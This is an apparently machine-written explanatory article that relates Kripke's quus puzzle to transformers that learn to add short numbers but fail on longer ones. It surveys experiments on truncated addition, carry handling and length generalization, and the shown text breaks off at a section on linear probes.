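# Length failures in neural-network addition as real cases of quus

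## Plus, quus and how a network is trained to add

Quus, or quaddition, is an arithmetical function that the American philosopher Saul Kripke made up for his book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). It gives the same results as addition for small numbers and different results for larger ones. Kripke used it to ask what makes it true that a person who has only added small numbers meant addition by "plus" rather than quaddition. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, can behave in a similar way. It can learn from examples to add numbers up to a certain length almost without error, and then get nearly every longer sum wrong. Such a network lacks length generalization, the ability to perform correctly on inputs longer than any in training. Researchers disagree on what this failure shows about what the network learned.

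### Kripke's example

Kripke wrote quaddition with the sign ⊕ and defined it in two lines:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Suppose that a person who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that she should have answered 5, because what she meant by "plus" in the past was quaddition. Her past sums cannot refute him, since addition and quaddition give the same answer for every one of them, such as 50 for 20 + 30. The choice of 57 is arbitrary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out, there is always some size of number that a given person has never dealt with, and the sceptic can choose a function that diverges from addition there.

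The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and he grants that the person remembers her past perfectly and makes no mistakes in calculating. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, "125" can be correct arithmetically, because it is the sum, and metalinguistically, because "+" as she uses it stands for addition. The sceptic disputes only whether it is metalinguistically correct. Kripke allows that the sceptic's suggestion is wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, then "some fact about my past usage" must show that it is. That fact must settle that she meant plus and not quus, and it must show why she is justified in answering 125.

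One natural reply is that she learned a method, adding in columns and carrying, and that this method gives 125. Sider lists this among the candidate answers in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*. The lecture notes *Kripkenstein* (2009) explain that it only postpones the problem, because any method is stated in further words, such as "count". The sceptic can claim that by "count" she meant "quount", an operation that matches counting in every case so far. Also, many people mean addition by "+" but could not state a method for it.

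Kripke took the puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used the example of a pupil continuing the series "+2". As Ginsborg (2020) retells it in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, the pupil continues correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The puzzle also arises without numbers. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of "tabair", which covers any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower and any chair found there.

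Computer scientists have applied the quus example to neural networks. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) opens with quus, then discusses networks that handle lists of up to 20 items but fail at 20,000 or well before. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) directly compares a network's training data to the person's past sums. A network's training range is the set of operand lengths, in digits, that occur in its training data. A quus-like function is any function that agrees with addition on the training range and differs from it somewhere beyond that range.

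### Three questions

Someone who calls a length failure "a real quus case" may be making any of three claims, which an imagined network helps to distinguish. The network was trained on numbers of up to three digits, and on longer numbers it ignores every digit to the left of the hundreds. For 128 + 367 it correctly gives 495. For 2128 + 5367 it also gives 495, but the sum is 7495.

The training examples do not determine a single function. Given any finite set of sums, one can pick a pair of numbers outside the set, assign it any value, and get a function that fits every example. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives a simpler case, a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its correct answers fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears and equally fit a rule about slitted and round pupils. Richer examples do not remove the problem. For *Differentiable Exact Learning*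 (2026), researchers trained networks on step-by-step traces of an expert procedure for adding, and they also built spurious adders that reproduce those traces. This underdetermination holds for every learner, human or artificial, including those that go on to add perfectly.

A trained network computes a definite function if it always outputs its most probable token, because its weights are fixed and each input leads to exactly one answer. A philosopher's post, *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025), observes that a language model follows a complex rule in any case, since it turns its input into a vector and repeatedly multiplies that vector by large matrices. The imagined network computes addition on numbers of up to three digits and something else on longer ones, and anybody can check this by typing in 2128 + 5367. Kripke's sceptic, by contrast, raised only a possibility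 about a person who in fact answers 125. Tests still cover only a sample of inputs, so a formula for the whole function remains a hypothesis unless someone derives it from the weights. A network may also be unable to accept longer sums. One small network, discussed again below, had room for 13 tokens, enough for a three-digit sum and nothing longer.

The researcher's answer key gives 7495, so it marks 495 as an error, but that standard comes from outside the network. 495 is correct by the network's own rule if that rule is "add the last three digits", and a mistake if the rule is addition. Knowing every output would not obviously settle which rule it is, because a person who means addition but makes regular mistakes also produces outputs that exactly fit some unusual function. Kripke's arguments about dispositions and machines bear on the view that no test result can show which rule the network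 follows.

A measured collapse in accuracy on long sums is evidence about which function a network computes. It does not strengthen the argument that finite examples fit more than one function, because that argument was already complete without it. It also does not establish that the network has its own rule under which its strange answers are correct.

### Column addition

The school method reduces every sum to one small step. Write the numbers one under the other, units under units, and start on the right. In each column add the two digits and the carry that arrives from the column before. Write down the last digit of the result, and pass a carry of 1 to the left if the result is ten or more. With a and b for the two digits and c for the incoming carry:

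written digit = the remainder of (a + b + c) on division by 10

outgoing carry = 1 if a + b + c is at least 10, and 0 otherwise

In 128 + 367, the units give 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, so the last digit of the answer is 5 and the carry is 1. The tens give 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, with nothing to carry. The hundreds give 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, so the answer is 495.

The step adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so it has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. A table of those cases and the instruction to keep moving left are enough to add numbers of any length. Addition is therefore a clean test of whether a learner has a general procedure, because a longer sum requires more repetitions of the step but no new arithmetic. Shintani (2026) notes in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* that the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100 already contain all 200 cases.

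Long sums can contain longer carry chains than the short sums used in training. A carry chain is a run of neighbouring columns through which one carry must pass. In 9995 + 5, for example, the units produce a carry, which turns the 9 in the tens column into a 10 and produces another carry, and so on until the result is 10000.

### Training a transformer on sums

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that might come next. In most small experiments on addition, every character is one token, so "128+367=495" is eleven tokens. The network's weights start out random. Training runs through many such strings and adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to raise the probability of the token that follows. Nobody programs in the 200 cases or the idea of a carry. To test the network, the researcher supplies the string through the equals sign, and the network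 produces the answer one token at a time, adding each new digit to the input before it computes the next.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a network of about 10.6 million weights this way. Only one in ten thousand pairs of numbers below 1000 consists of two one-digit numbers, so a random sample would leave out nearly all the short sums. Their training set of 10,000 examples therefore included all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9000 three-digit sums, with a balanced number of carries. Some researchers also restrict what the training rewards. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), training rewards only the digits of the result, which makes sense because the operands are random and cannot be predicted.

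The usual way of writing numbers is awkward for a network that produces its answer from left to right, because the leading digit comes first and can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 4444 + 5555 is 9999, but 4445 + 5555 is 10000. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes this problem for five-digit sums, where the network must produce the first digit of the answer immediately after the equals sign. Lee and colleagues state as a lemma that any procedure that outputs the digits of a sum from the most significant down must have access to all the digits of both numbers from the start.

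For this reason many researchers have the network write its answer backwards, units first, so that 128 + 367 becomes 594. Lee and colleagues show in a second lemma that, in this order, each digit of the answer requires only the two digits of its own column and the carry from the column before. The carry does not appear in the string, but it is easy to recover, because the previous column produced a carry exactly when its answer digit is smaller than the sum of its two operand digits. In the example, 5 is smaller than 8 + 7, so the tens column receives a 1.

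In their experiments, accuracy on sums of up to three digits levelled off a little above 85% when answers were in the usual order, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, the network went from failure to near-perfect addition at around 2500 examples. Some later work also reverses the operands, as in the reversed task of *Procedural Pretraining*. Reversal makes the column method available to the network, but that doesn't mean it learns as a child does. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained transformers to add four numbers at once and varied the order of the answer digits. The networks mastered the leading digit first and the units last, whatever the order.

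A transformer also needs information about the order of its tokens. Its central operation, attention, compares tokens by their content and does not by itself take account of their positions. Without position information, a network would have trouble telling 128 from 821, since they contain the same digits. Position encodings supply this information. Some number the places in the sequence, and others give the distances between tokens. Encoding position is difficult for addition because a digit's value depends on its column, and the same column falls at different places in sums of different lengths. The third token in "12+34=46" is the plus sign, but in "128+367=495" it is the units digit of the first number. How much of the addition rule particular encodings build in is a question for later.

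### Held-out sums and longer sums

Most results in this field are figures for exact match, the share of sums for which every digit of the answer is right. A network that gets each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 82% on 20-digit answers and 55% on 60-digit answers. Some decline with length is therefore expected of any adder that makes occasional slips, but such slips would not explain a fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero within two or three extra digits.

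The meaning of a test score depends on where the test sums come from. Machine learning researchers usually hold some examples back from training and test on those. For addition, this rules out plain memorization. There are 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers, and the network in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* trained on 1.8 million of them, fewer than one in five thousand. Lee and colleagues kept 500 of the numbers below 1000 out of the training sums entirely. With reversed answers, their network still scored 100% on sums that involved the missing numbers.

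Held-out sums of the same lengths as the training sums are a weak test of whether a network has learned a general procedure. Shintani wrote a simple program that only looks up column steps from its training sums. It scored 100% when Shintani held out a random fifth of the two-digit sums, but zero when Shintani held out the sums with carry chains instead. A transformer trained on all the two-digit sums reached 92% exact match on them but 0.02% on three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, although its training had included all 200 column steps. It scored just as badly on the two-digit sums when each number had an extra zero in front, as in 049+007, so larger numbers were not the only difficulty. A test on longer numbers can change the layout of the problem as well as its size.

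Tests of length generalization use sums from outside the training range. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains networks on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tests them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. It counts an answer as correct only if the whole output is right, including the token that marks its end. Barman and colleagues divide the longer sums into a near band, one or two digits beyond the training range, and a far band, three or four digits beyond it. They trained SmolLM-135M, a small language model, on numbers of up to six digits, and it scored 94.67% within that range, 15.85% in the near band and zero in the far band.

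Failure of this kind is common but not universal. According to a survey of earlier work in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), transformers with special formats and encodings had reached two to three times their training length, with high but imperfect exact match. The networks in *Differentiable Exact Learning* have a different design and learn from traces of the procedure instead of bare sums. Several of them added 5000-digit numbers, the longest tested, after training on numbers of at most three digits. Training on short examples therefore doesn't always lead to failure on long ones, and an explanation of the transformers' failures has to refer to the transformers and how they were trained.

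### Four views

There are four competing views of these failures. On the first, the network has learned a different, quus-like function, and its answers to long sums are the values of that function. On the second, which Barman and colleagues favour, the network has no general procedure and has only matched patterns that happen to give the right answers in short sums. On the third, which is more charitable, the network can add, in the sense that it can carry out the column step, but it fails to match up the right digits once the numbers get longer. On the fourth, which is the most sceptical and the closest to Kripke's own argument, no test result, whether a failure or a success, can show which rule a network follows.

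## The view that the network has learned a different function

On this view, a network that gets every long sum wrong has learned a function other than addition. Its wrong answers are the correct values of that function, and the network is an actual quadder. If so, it is not producing random digits, stopping early or copying one of the operands.

Every network computes some function, since even a disorderly list of answers defines one. The view that the network has learned a different function therefore has content only if that function has a short description that also gives the network's answers to sums that were not used to find it. The network imagined earlier, which ignores every digit to the left of the hundreds, would pass this test, and such networks exist.

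### Truncated addition

In *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer transformer on 10,000 sums of numbers below 1000. They padded each operand with zeros to five digits and the answer to six, reversed the answer, and left out the plus and equals signs. So 349 + 705 = 1054 became 0034900705450100, which is 00349, then 00705, then 001054 reversed.

The network soon reached nearly 100% on held-out sums of the same lengths. On longer sums, exact match stayed at 0% from the start of training to the end. The wrong answers had a pattern, however. For 1,349 + 2,705, which is 4,054, the network gave 1,054, the answer to 349 + 705. Xu and colleagues then compared the network's outputs with a formula on every pair of numbers below 10,000 and found them identical:

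f(a, b) = (a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000)

Here a mod 1000 is the remainder when a is divided by 1000, which is its last three digits. This function, truncated addition, shortens the operands but not the result, so 349 + 705 still gives 1054, not 54. The comparison covered 100 million pairs, and 99% of them include at least one number outside the training range. Nearly all the support for the formula therefore comes from sums unlike those in training.

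When the researchers changed the thousands digit of one or both operands, the probabilities that the network assigned to each possible next digit hardly changed. A similar result appeared in multiplication. A network trained on products of three-digit numbers answered 3,128 × 4,256 with 32,768, which is the product of 128 and 256.

Truncated addition is quus-like in the full sense. It agrees with addition whenever both numbers are below 1000. If either number is 1000 or more, its value falls short of the sum by at least 1000, so a network that computes it should score 0% on those problems, as this one did. It is in one respect more natural than Kripke's function, because it can be defined in one line without the switch at 57 that quus needs. If someone objects that the network adds correctly up to 999 and then breaks down, a defender of the view can answer that the network's procedure stays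 the same at 1000 and only the relation between its answers and the true sums changes.

### Columns that never varied

The networks had absolute position encodings, which number the places, so a network could learn separately what to do with the digit in each place. In every training example, the thousands place of both operands held a zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the examples, and a digit that never changes cannot help to predict the answer. Training therefore pushed the network to use the units, tens and hundreds digits, but not the thousands digit.

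This explains why the network did not learn to use the thousands digit, but it does not strictly imply that the network will ignore one. A network that wrote 999 whenever the thousands digit was non-zero would fit the training sums just as well. Researchers have found by experiment that trained networks do ignore such digits. Why training leads to this continuation and not another is a question for learning theory.

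Two variants of the experiment show that the failure can occur even when the test numbers are no longer than the training numbers. In one, Xu and colleagues trained a network on sums in which the units digit of both operands was always zero. When the test numbers had other units digits, the network treated those digits as zeros, so it would compute 347 + 285 as 340 + 280, or 620, instead of 632. In the other variant, the tens digit was always zero in training, and the network ignored the tens. It would compute the same sum as 307 + 205, or 512. Both networks scored 100% on sums like those in training and 0% on the rest, and all their wrong answers fitted the corresponding formula. The networks ignored whichever column had never varied in training, and restricting the training numbers to three digits is the most common way to produce such a column.

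The layout of the numbers also determines which digits a network gets right. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) wrote numbers from the left and filled the unused places on the right with a padding symbol. They trained a network with absolute encodings to add five-digit numbers without carrying, so that 99 and 45 give 34. On longer numbers, it got only the five leftmost digits right, because they stood in the places that training had covered. Truncated addition, by contrast, keeps the lowest digits of each number. The errors are regular in both cases, as the view predicts, but the choice of padding, rather than anything in the sums, determined which digits this network handled correctly.

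### The formula for n digits

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, extend the formula to training on numbers of any length n. Their argument for absolute encodings goes through the answer from the units upwards. In the lowest n places, training covers the combinations of digits and carries, so the network learns the column step. In the next place, the answers in training contain only the final carry, which is 0 or 1. A longer sum may require any digit from 0 to 9 there, but the network has learned to write only a 0 or a 1 and to choose between them by looking at the columns below. In every place further left it has learned to write 0. The whole output is then

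f(a, b) = (a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ)

The theorem is labeled informal, and its proof has gaps. The proof assumes unlimited training. It also relies on a result that transformers can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, which concerns what a network could represent, not what training will find. Its decisive step is the claim that the output does not depend on the digits in column n + 1, which training on zeros alone cannot guarantee.

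The case for this view therefore rests mainly on the experiments. A six-layer network was trained on 100,000 sums in which the longer number had four digits. It scored 100% on all sums of up to four digits and 0% at every length from five to nine. When Xu and colleagues marked the same outputs against truncated addition, the network scored 100% at every length. Networks trained on five-digit or six-digit numbers, or on a mixture of two neighbouring lengths, showed the same pattern with different cut-offs.

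One network, trained only on sums of two four-digit numbers, got only 72.6% of three-digit sums right. Truncated addition and ordinary addition agree on such sums, so neither function describes its errors. The 2024 paper also describes a case in which a network departs from addition only below the training range. If the leading digits of both numbers are always 6 or more in training, every sum carries a 1 into a new highest place, and the network learns to put a 1 there. It then writes that 1 for shorter numbers as well.

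### Modulo 100 and modulo 101

The formula also explains a puzzle about remainders. Adding modulo 100 means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100. Jelassi and colleagues found that networks could learn this on five-digit numbers and often extend it to longer ones. None of their networks learned to add modulo 101, even on five-digit numbers, though the task looks almost the same. Networks did learn to multiply modulo 101 within the training range, but they failed beyond it.

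Xu and colleagues trained networks to add four-digit numbers modulo 101, then tested them on longer ones. According to their theory, the networks learned to drop any digits before the last four, add the shortened numbers, and take the remainder. This gives the right answer modulo 100, where the remainder depends only on the last two digits, but can give the wrong one modulo 101, where every digit matters. For example, 12,345 + 23,456 is 35,801, which leaves a remainder of 47 when divided by 101. Without the leading digits, the sum is 2,345 + 3,456 = 5,801, which leaves 44.

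The truncated answer can still be right by coincidence. Let A and B stand for the parts of the two numbers that the network ignores, such as 1 and 2 in the example. Modulo 101, the answer is right exactly when A + B is a multiple of 101, which happens for about one long sum in 101. It can never happen with five-digit numbers, because A and B are then single digits and add up to at most 18. The same reasoning yields a prediction for every modulus and length:

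| Modulus | Predicted accuracy beyond four digits | Measured accuracy at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| 101 | 0% at five digits, then 0.99% | 0.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 |
| 150 | 33.3% | 33.2, 33.6, 32.3, 33.0, 33.7 |
| 151 | 0% at five digits, then 0.66% | 0.0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 |
| 201 | 0% at five and six digits, then 0.50% | 0.0, 0.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 |

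This is perhaps the best evidence for the view. The formula specifies which sums the network will get right, and they are the ones where a different function happens to give the correct answer. Without the formula, a score of 1% on long sums might look like luck or the last remnant of an ability to add. When marked against the truncated formula, the network for modulo 101 scored 100% at all lengths. The fit was looser for some other moduli, falling to between 90% and 97% on the longer numbers for 201.

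### Addition with limited carries

With relative position encodings, which give distances between tokens, a network can apply what it has learned about one column to any other, including columns further left than any in training. For such networks, Xu and colleagues predict another quus-like function. They assume that each digit of the answer depends on its own column and the n − 1 columns to its right. Those n − 1 columns are usually enough to determine the incoming carry, but not when each of them adds up to exactly 9. A carry from further right would then pass through all of them, and the network has no access to the column where it began.

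Suppose a function computes each digit of a sum from a window of three columns, the digit's own and the two to its right, and assumes that no carry enters the window. It correctly adds all numbers of up to two digits. In 55,555 + 44,445, the units add up to 10 and every other column to 9, so the carry from the units should run the whole length of the sum and produce 100,000. The function correctly writes 0 for the units, tens and hundreds, since their windows include the units column. For the thousands, the window contains the thousands, hundreds and tens, which each add up to 9 and produce no carry, so the function writes 9. It also writes 9 for the ten-thousands and nothing above them, which gives 99,000.

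The example also shows an error in the theory. With the same window, 555 + 445 comes out as 0 instead of 1000, because the window for the thousands digit does not reach the units column. But for n = 3 this sum is within the training range, where the network is supposed to be right. The window must have n + 1 columns to give the correct answer for all sums of two n-digit numbers.

Xu and colleagues state that the probability of failure on longer sums is less than 1/10ⁿ⁻¹. Two random digits add up to 9 in 10 cases out of 100, so the chance that n − 1 particular columns all do so is 1/10ⁿ⁻¹. An error also requires a carry from beyond the window. The bound is therefore correct for a single digit of the answer. But a long sum has many places where a long carry chain can start, and one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. A column produces a carry by itself in 45 cases out of 100. In a sum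 of two L-digit numbers, the expected number of chains long enough to cause an error is therefore

0.45 × (L − n + 1) / 10ⁿ⁻¹

This exceeds the stated bound once the numbers are two digits longer than those in training. With n = 3, the function would get about 8% of 20-digit sums wrong and about 99% of 1000-digit sums. A larger n delays the decline, but for any n the share of correct answers approaches zero as the sums lengthen. Unlike quus and truncated addition, limited-carry addition has no boundary beyond which it is always wrong.

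The 2024 paper reports no experiments of its own on this prediction but cites earlier results, including those of Jelassi and colleagues. Their networks with absolute encodings, trained on numbers of up to five digits, were at most 3.1% accurate on six-digit sums and 0% accurate on the longer sums tested. With relative encodings, the best results were 99.9% at ten digits and 98.3% at fifteen, which fits the prediction that generalizing to longer sums should be possible. But at twenty digits, the best result in the same comparison was 21.3%, whereas limited-carry addition with n = 5 would still be right on more than 99.9% of sums.

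The errors also differ from the predicted ones. Jelassi and colleagues examined a network that got 57% of 20-digit sums right. Almost all its failures occurred in sums with at least two consecutive carries, but about 98% of random 20-digit sums meet that condition, and longer runs of carries did not make failure more likely. The wrong digits were also concentrated in the two highest places, whereas a limited window would cause errors wherever a long run of carries occurred.

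The order in which a network writes its digits gives another reason to doubt that relative encodings must lead to this function. Lee and colleagues showed that a network writing its answer backwards can recover each carry from the preceding column and the answer digit it has just written. It would then need to look back only one column, however long the chain of carries. Jelassi and colleagues' networks could not use this method because they produced all digits of the answer at once. Limited-carry addition remains a clear example of what a quus-like function could be, but neither paper shows a network whose answers match it.

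### The carry flag

Shintani's network poses a difficulty for the view but also gives it some support. The network learned two-digit sums, but putting an extra leading zero in the same sums reduced its exact-match accuracy from 92% to 0.08%, averaged over five training runs.

Truncated addition cannot describe this failure, since 049 and 49 are the same number and the truncated sum would be correct. No function of numbers can describe it. Addition and quus each have one value for 49 and 7, however the numbers are written, but this network's answer depended on the spelling, so it computed a function of strings of characters. The difference does not show in Xu and colleagues' experiments, because their padded format gives each number only one spelling. A defender can still say that the network is a quadder relative to a fixed notation, but this claim is weaker than the original.

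Shintani then reduced the layout problem by adding the three-digit spellings of the same sums to the training set. With absolute encodings, this raised exact match on the respelled sums to 44%, though accuracy in the original format dropped to 59%. The training set still contained no operand above 99, and a network trained on this mix made a more quus-like error in the hundreds place of the answer. When two numbers below 100 are added, the hundreds digit is 1 if a carry arrives from the tens and 0 if it does not. A network can therefore treat the hundreds digit as a flag for the carry. Both this rule and the school rule of adding the hundreds digits and the carry give the correct digit on every training sum. They differ only when an operand has a nonzero hundreds digit. For 289 + 173 = 462, the flag rule gives 1 in the hundreds place and the school rule gives 4.

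To find out which rule the network had adopted, Shintani compared the scores it assigned to the two candidate digits. Across three kinds of test sum, the flag digit led the true digit by an average of about 99 to 288. More examples of the old sort left the flag digit ahead, but examples chosen to distinguish the two rules put the true digit ahead by 30 to 110. The evidence comes from outputs, scores and attention patterns, and Shintani did not trace the rule in the weights. The rule agrees with truncated addition at this one place. For 289 and 173, adding the last two digits of each gives 89 + 73 = 162, whose leading 1 is the carry flag.

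Correcting the flag rule raised exact match on genuine three-digit sums only to between 2.5% and 4.5%, so the rule was not the network's only mistake. The network now got the top two digits of the answer right in up to 69% of cases, but it seldom put the right lower digits after them. Further examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised exact match to between 54% and 70%. The same treatment gave 72% to 75% in a larger, two-layer network. When that network got the top two digits right but the sum wrong, the tens digit was the only wrong digit in at least 95% of cases. Examples aimed at the tens digit then raised exact match on the hardest group of sums from 66% to 82%.

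Shintani concludes that the failure has several separable stages, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network faultlessly computes a single deviant function. The flag is a definite rule for one digit, but no comparably short rule emerged for the whole answer.

### Larger networks and unpadded numbers

Truncated addition has appeared in networks of several sizes, so it is probably not a peculiarity of very small ones. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with three sizes of network and with 20,000 and 50,000 training sums. In every case, the networks got no better at long sums with more training, and their answers came closer to the truncated formula, approaching complete agreement. The six-layer network of the 2024 paper behaved in the same way.

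Lack of capacity to add is also a poor explanation. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) analysed 44 two- and three-layer transformers trained on addition, subtraction or both, with questions of 5 to 15 digits. Those trained only on addition arrived at a common and highly accurate algorithm, so small networks can add at a given length. Still, all these networks are tiny compared with a commercial language model, and the suggestion in *It Ain't That Bad* that its results might extend to large models is an extrapolation.

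Padding is a more serious limitation, because truncated addition arises from places that are present in every training string and always hold zeros. Ordinary text has no such places, since longer numbers take up more room. Barman and colleagues trained several existing language models on sums without this padding, and accuracy still collapsed. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, fell from 94.44% accuracy within the training range to 0.10% on numbers one or two digits longer. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on up to 20 digits, fell from 76.12% to zero. The collapse therefore does not depend on fixed-width zeros, but which function the network learns might. The researchers report how often the answers were wrong, but not what the wrong answers were.

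Some of their figures do rule out truncated addition as a complete description. That function is wrong on every sum beyond the training range, so a network that computed it would get none of them right. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, scored 13.60% on numbers one or two digits longer and 2.29% on those three or four digits longer. Its answers might follow some other short formula, but nobody has produced one.

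Errors in large commercial models are often orderly without forming a single function. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues gave six models, most of them from 2025, sums of numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Depending on the model, between 55.6% and 92.4% of the errors were of two recognizable kinds. In one, the model shifted an operand sideways before adding. In the other, it carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when a column added up to 10.

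A shift does have a short formula. Adding 555,555 and 123,456 with the first number one place too far to the left amounts to computing 5,555,550 + 123,456. But the models shifted the operands in only some sums, and Bie and colleagues counted an answer as shifted if its first six digits matched the shifted sum, since further mistakes often followed. The carrying errors look even less like the values of a deviant function. They were largely consistent with a fixed, independent probability of a slip at each borderline column. If that probability is p, a sum with k such columns comes out right with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. This describes how often a model errs, but unlike truncated addition, it doesn't determine the model's answer to a given sum.

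*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a formula relating accuracy to length, assuming that a model works the same way at every length. The formula fitted the addition results of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but not those of Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. The authors suggest that Gemini Pro may choose different algorithms for different lengths. When they prompted it to follow a specified digit-by-digit method, its accuracy fitted the formula.

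## The view that the network has only matched patterns in short sums

Truncated addition is a single formula that reproduces all the answers of the network it describes. According to the pattern-matching view, most length failures have no such formula behind them. A network adds short numbers correctly because it has learned regularities that hold for the lengths in its training sums but fail for longer numbers. Its answers to long sums are by-products of patterns it learned from short ones. Such a network is not a quadder either, because quaddition is a rule that covers every pair of numbers.

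Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, holds a very strict version of the view. Wei argues that because addition has no exceptions, any accuracy below 100% proves that a model has learned a statistical pattern that happens to agree with the right answers in training. This standard is too strict, because people who can certainly add make slips in long sums. Barman and colleagues allow for slips. They hold that a learner that has the rule may get gradually worse as the numbers grow, because of limits on memory or precision, but that its accuracy should not drop suddenly.

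### The argument from finite use

Barman and colleagues compare a model's training data to the past sums in Kripke's puzzle. They conclude from this that success within the training range, or even on some longer test sums, cannot show that a model has acquired the rule for addition. They also predict that a model that had acquired the rule should keep adding correctly past the training range, because extra digits make the input larger but don't change the rule. If a model had learned only regularities of its training data, it should score well within the range and very poorly beyond it.

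Barman and colleagues also consider a reply from learning theory. A learner can handle a universal claim, such as "all the numbers in this sequence are positive", by assuming it is true and changing its mind once if a counterexample turns up. They answer that this method depends on the words keeping the same meaning as the sequence grows, which Kripke's sceptic disputes.

In their view, examples alone do not supply abstraction or recursion. Abstraction replaces particular numbers with variables, and recursion applies a finite step to its own results as many times as necessary. Column addition depends on both. Its step works for any two digits and any incoming carry, and it repeats in each column with the carry from the previous one.

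The sceptical part of this argument applies equally to a learner that never makes a mistake, so it does not support the prediction that accuracy will collapse. A collapse also would not show that the model has no rule, because a quadder follows a rule and would still fail at addition once either number reached 57.

### Accuracy past the training range

Barman and colleagues trained six existing language models on 50,000 sums each. The longest training numbers had 6 digits for the three smallest models and 15, 20 or 30 digits for the others. They tested each model on 2,000 sums within the training range and 2,000 in each of the near and far bands beyond it. The scores are the share of answers that were exactly right, averaged over three training runs.

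They also varied how the models received numbers. In the plain format, the model read and wrote ordinary text, such as "372 + 158 =". In the column format, one special token replaced each number, and an encoder turned the number's value into a vector. A separate decoder, which had the digits of both numbers lined up by column, wrote the answer from the units upwards, so 530 was written as 0, 3, 5. In the auxiliary format, the model still read and wrote text, but each number's tokens also received a vector that encoded its value. Extra training targets rewarded the model for representing features such as a digit's column and the pattern of carries.

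| Model | Longest training numbers | Format | Within training range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | plain | 30.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | column | 99.50% | 58.34% | 1.36% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | plain | 36.42% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | column | 100.00% | 58.96% | 1.47% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | plain | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0.00% |
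| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | column | 99.30% | 59.27% | 1.47% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | plain | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | auxiliary | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | plain | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | auxiliary | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | plain | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | auxiliary | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

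Occasional slips cannot explain these declines. Suppose Lucie-7B's errors within the training range were independent slips, equally likely in every column, and all lengths from 1 to 30 digits were equally common in the test. The model would then still get about 97% of 32-digit sums right. It actually scored 13.60% on numbers of 31 and 32 digits. The plain results for GPT-2 small and OPT-125M are much weaker evidence, because these models got only about a third of the sums right within the training range and so had little accuracy to lose.

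The other formats raised accuracy in every band but did not remove the decline. Barman and colleagues conclude that better ways of representing numbers help a model use the structure of arithmetic near its training range but do not teach it the rule. They conclude the same about a position encoding that marks digit columns, although Qwen3-0.6B generalized further with it.

The improvements are also a problem for this view. Qwen3-0.6B went from 0% to 73.40% on numbers one or two digits beyond its training range, even though the sums it trained on still stopped at 20 digits. Part of the failure in the plain format therefore came from handling long numerals rather than from lacking a rule for adding them. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the numerals and whether it can apply the procedure.

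With the column format, three different language models scored almost the same, between 58% and 60% in the near band and about 1.4% in the far band. This agreement would be a coincidence if each model had learned its own patterns. It may instead come from a systematic limit of the decoder they shared, but checking this would require the wrong answers, which were not reported.

### The last digit of the sum

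Barman and colleagues also looked inside Llama-3.2-1B with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a property, such as the last digit of a number, from the values inside the network. If it succeeds on inputs it was not fitted on, the network represents the property in an easily readable form. The researchers fitted probes on 9,000 pairs of numbers below 1000 and tested them on 3,000 other pairs, using the network's state just before it answers.

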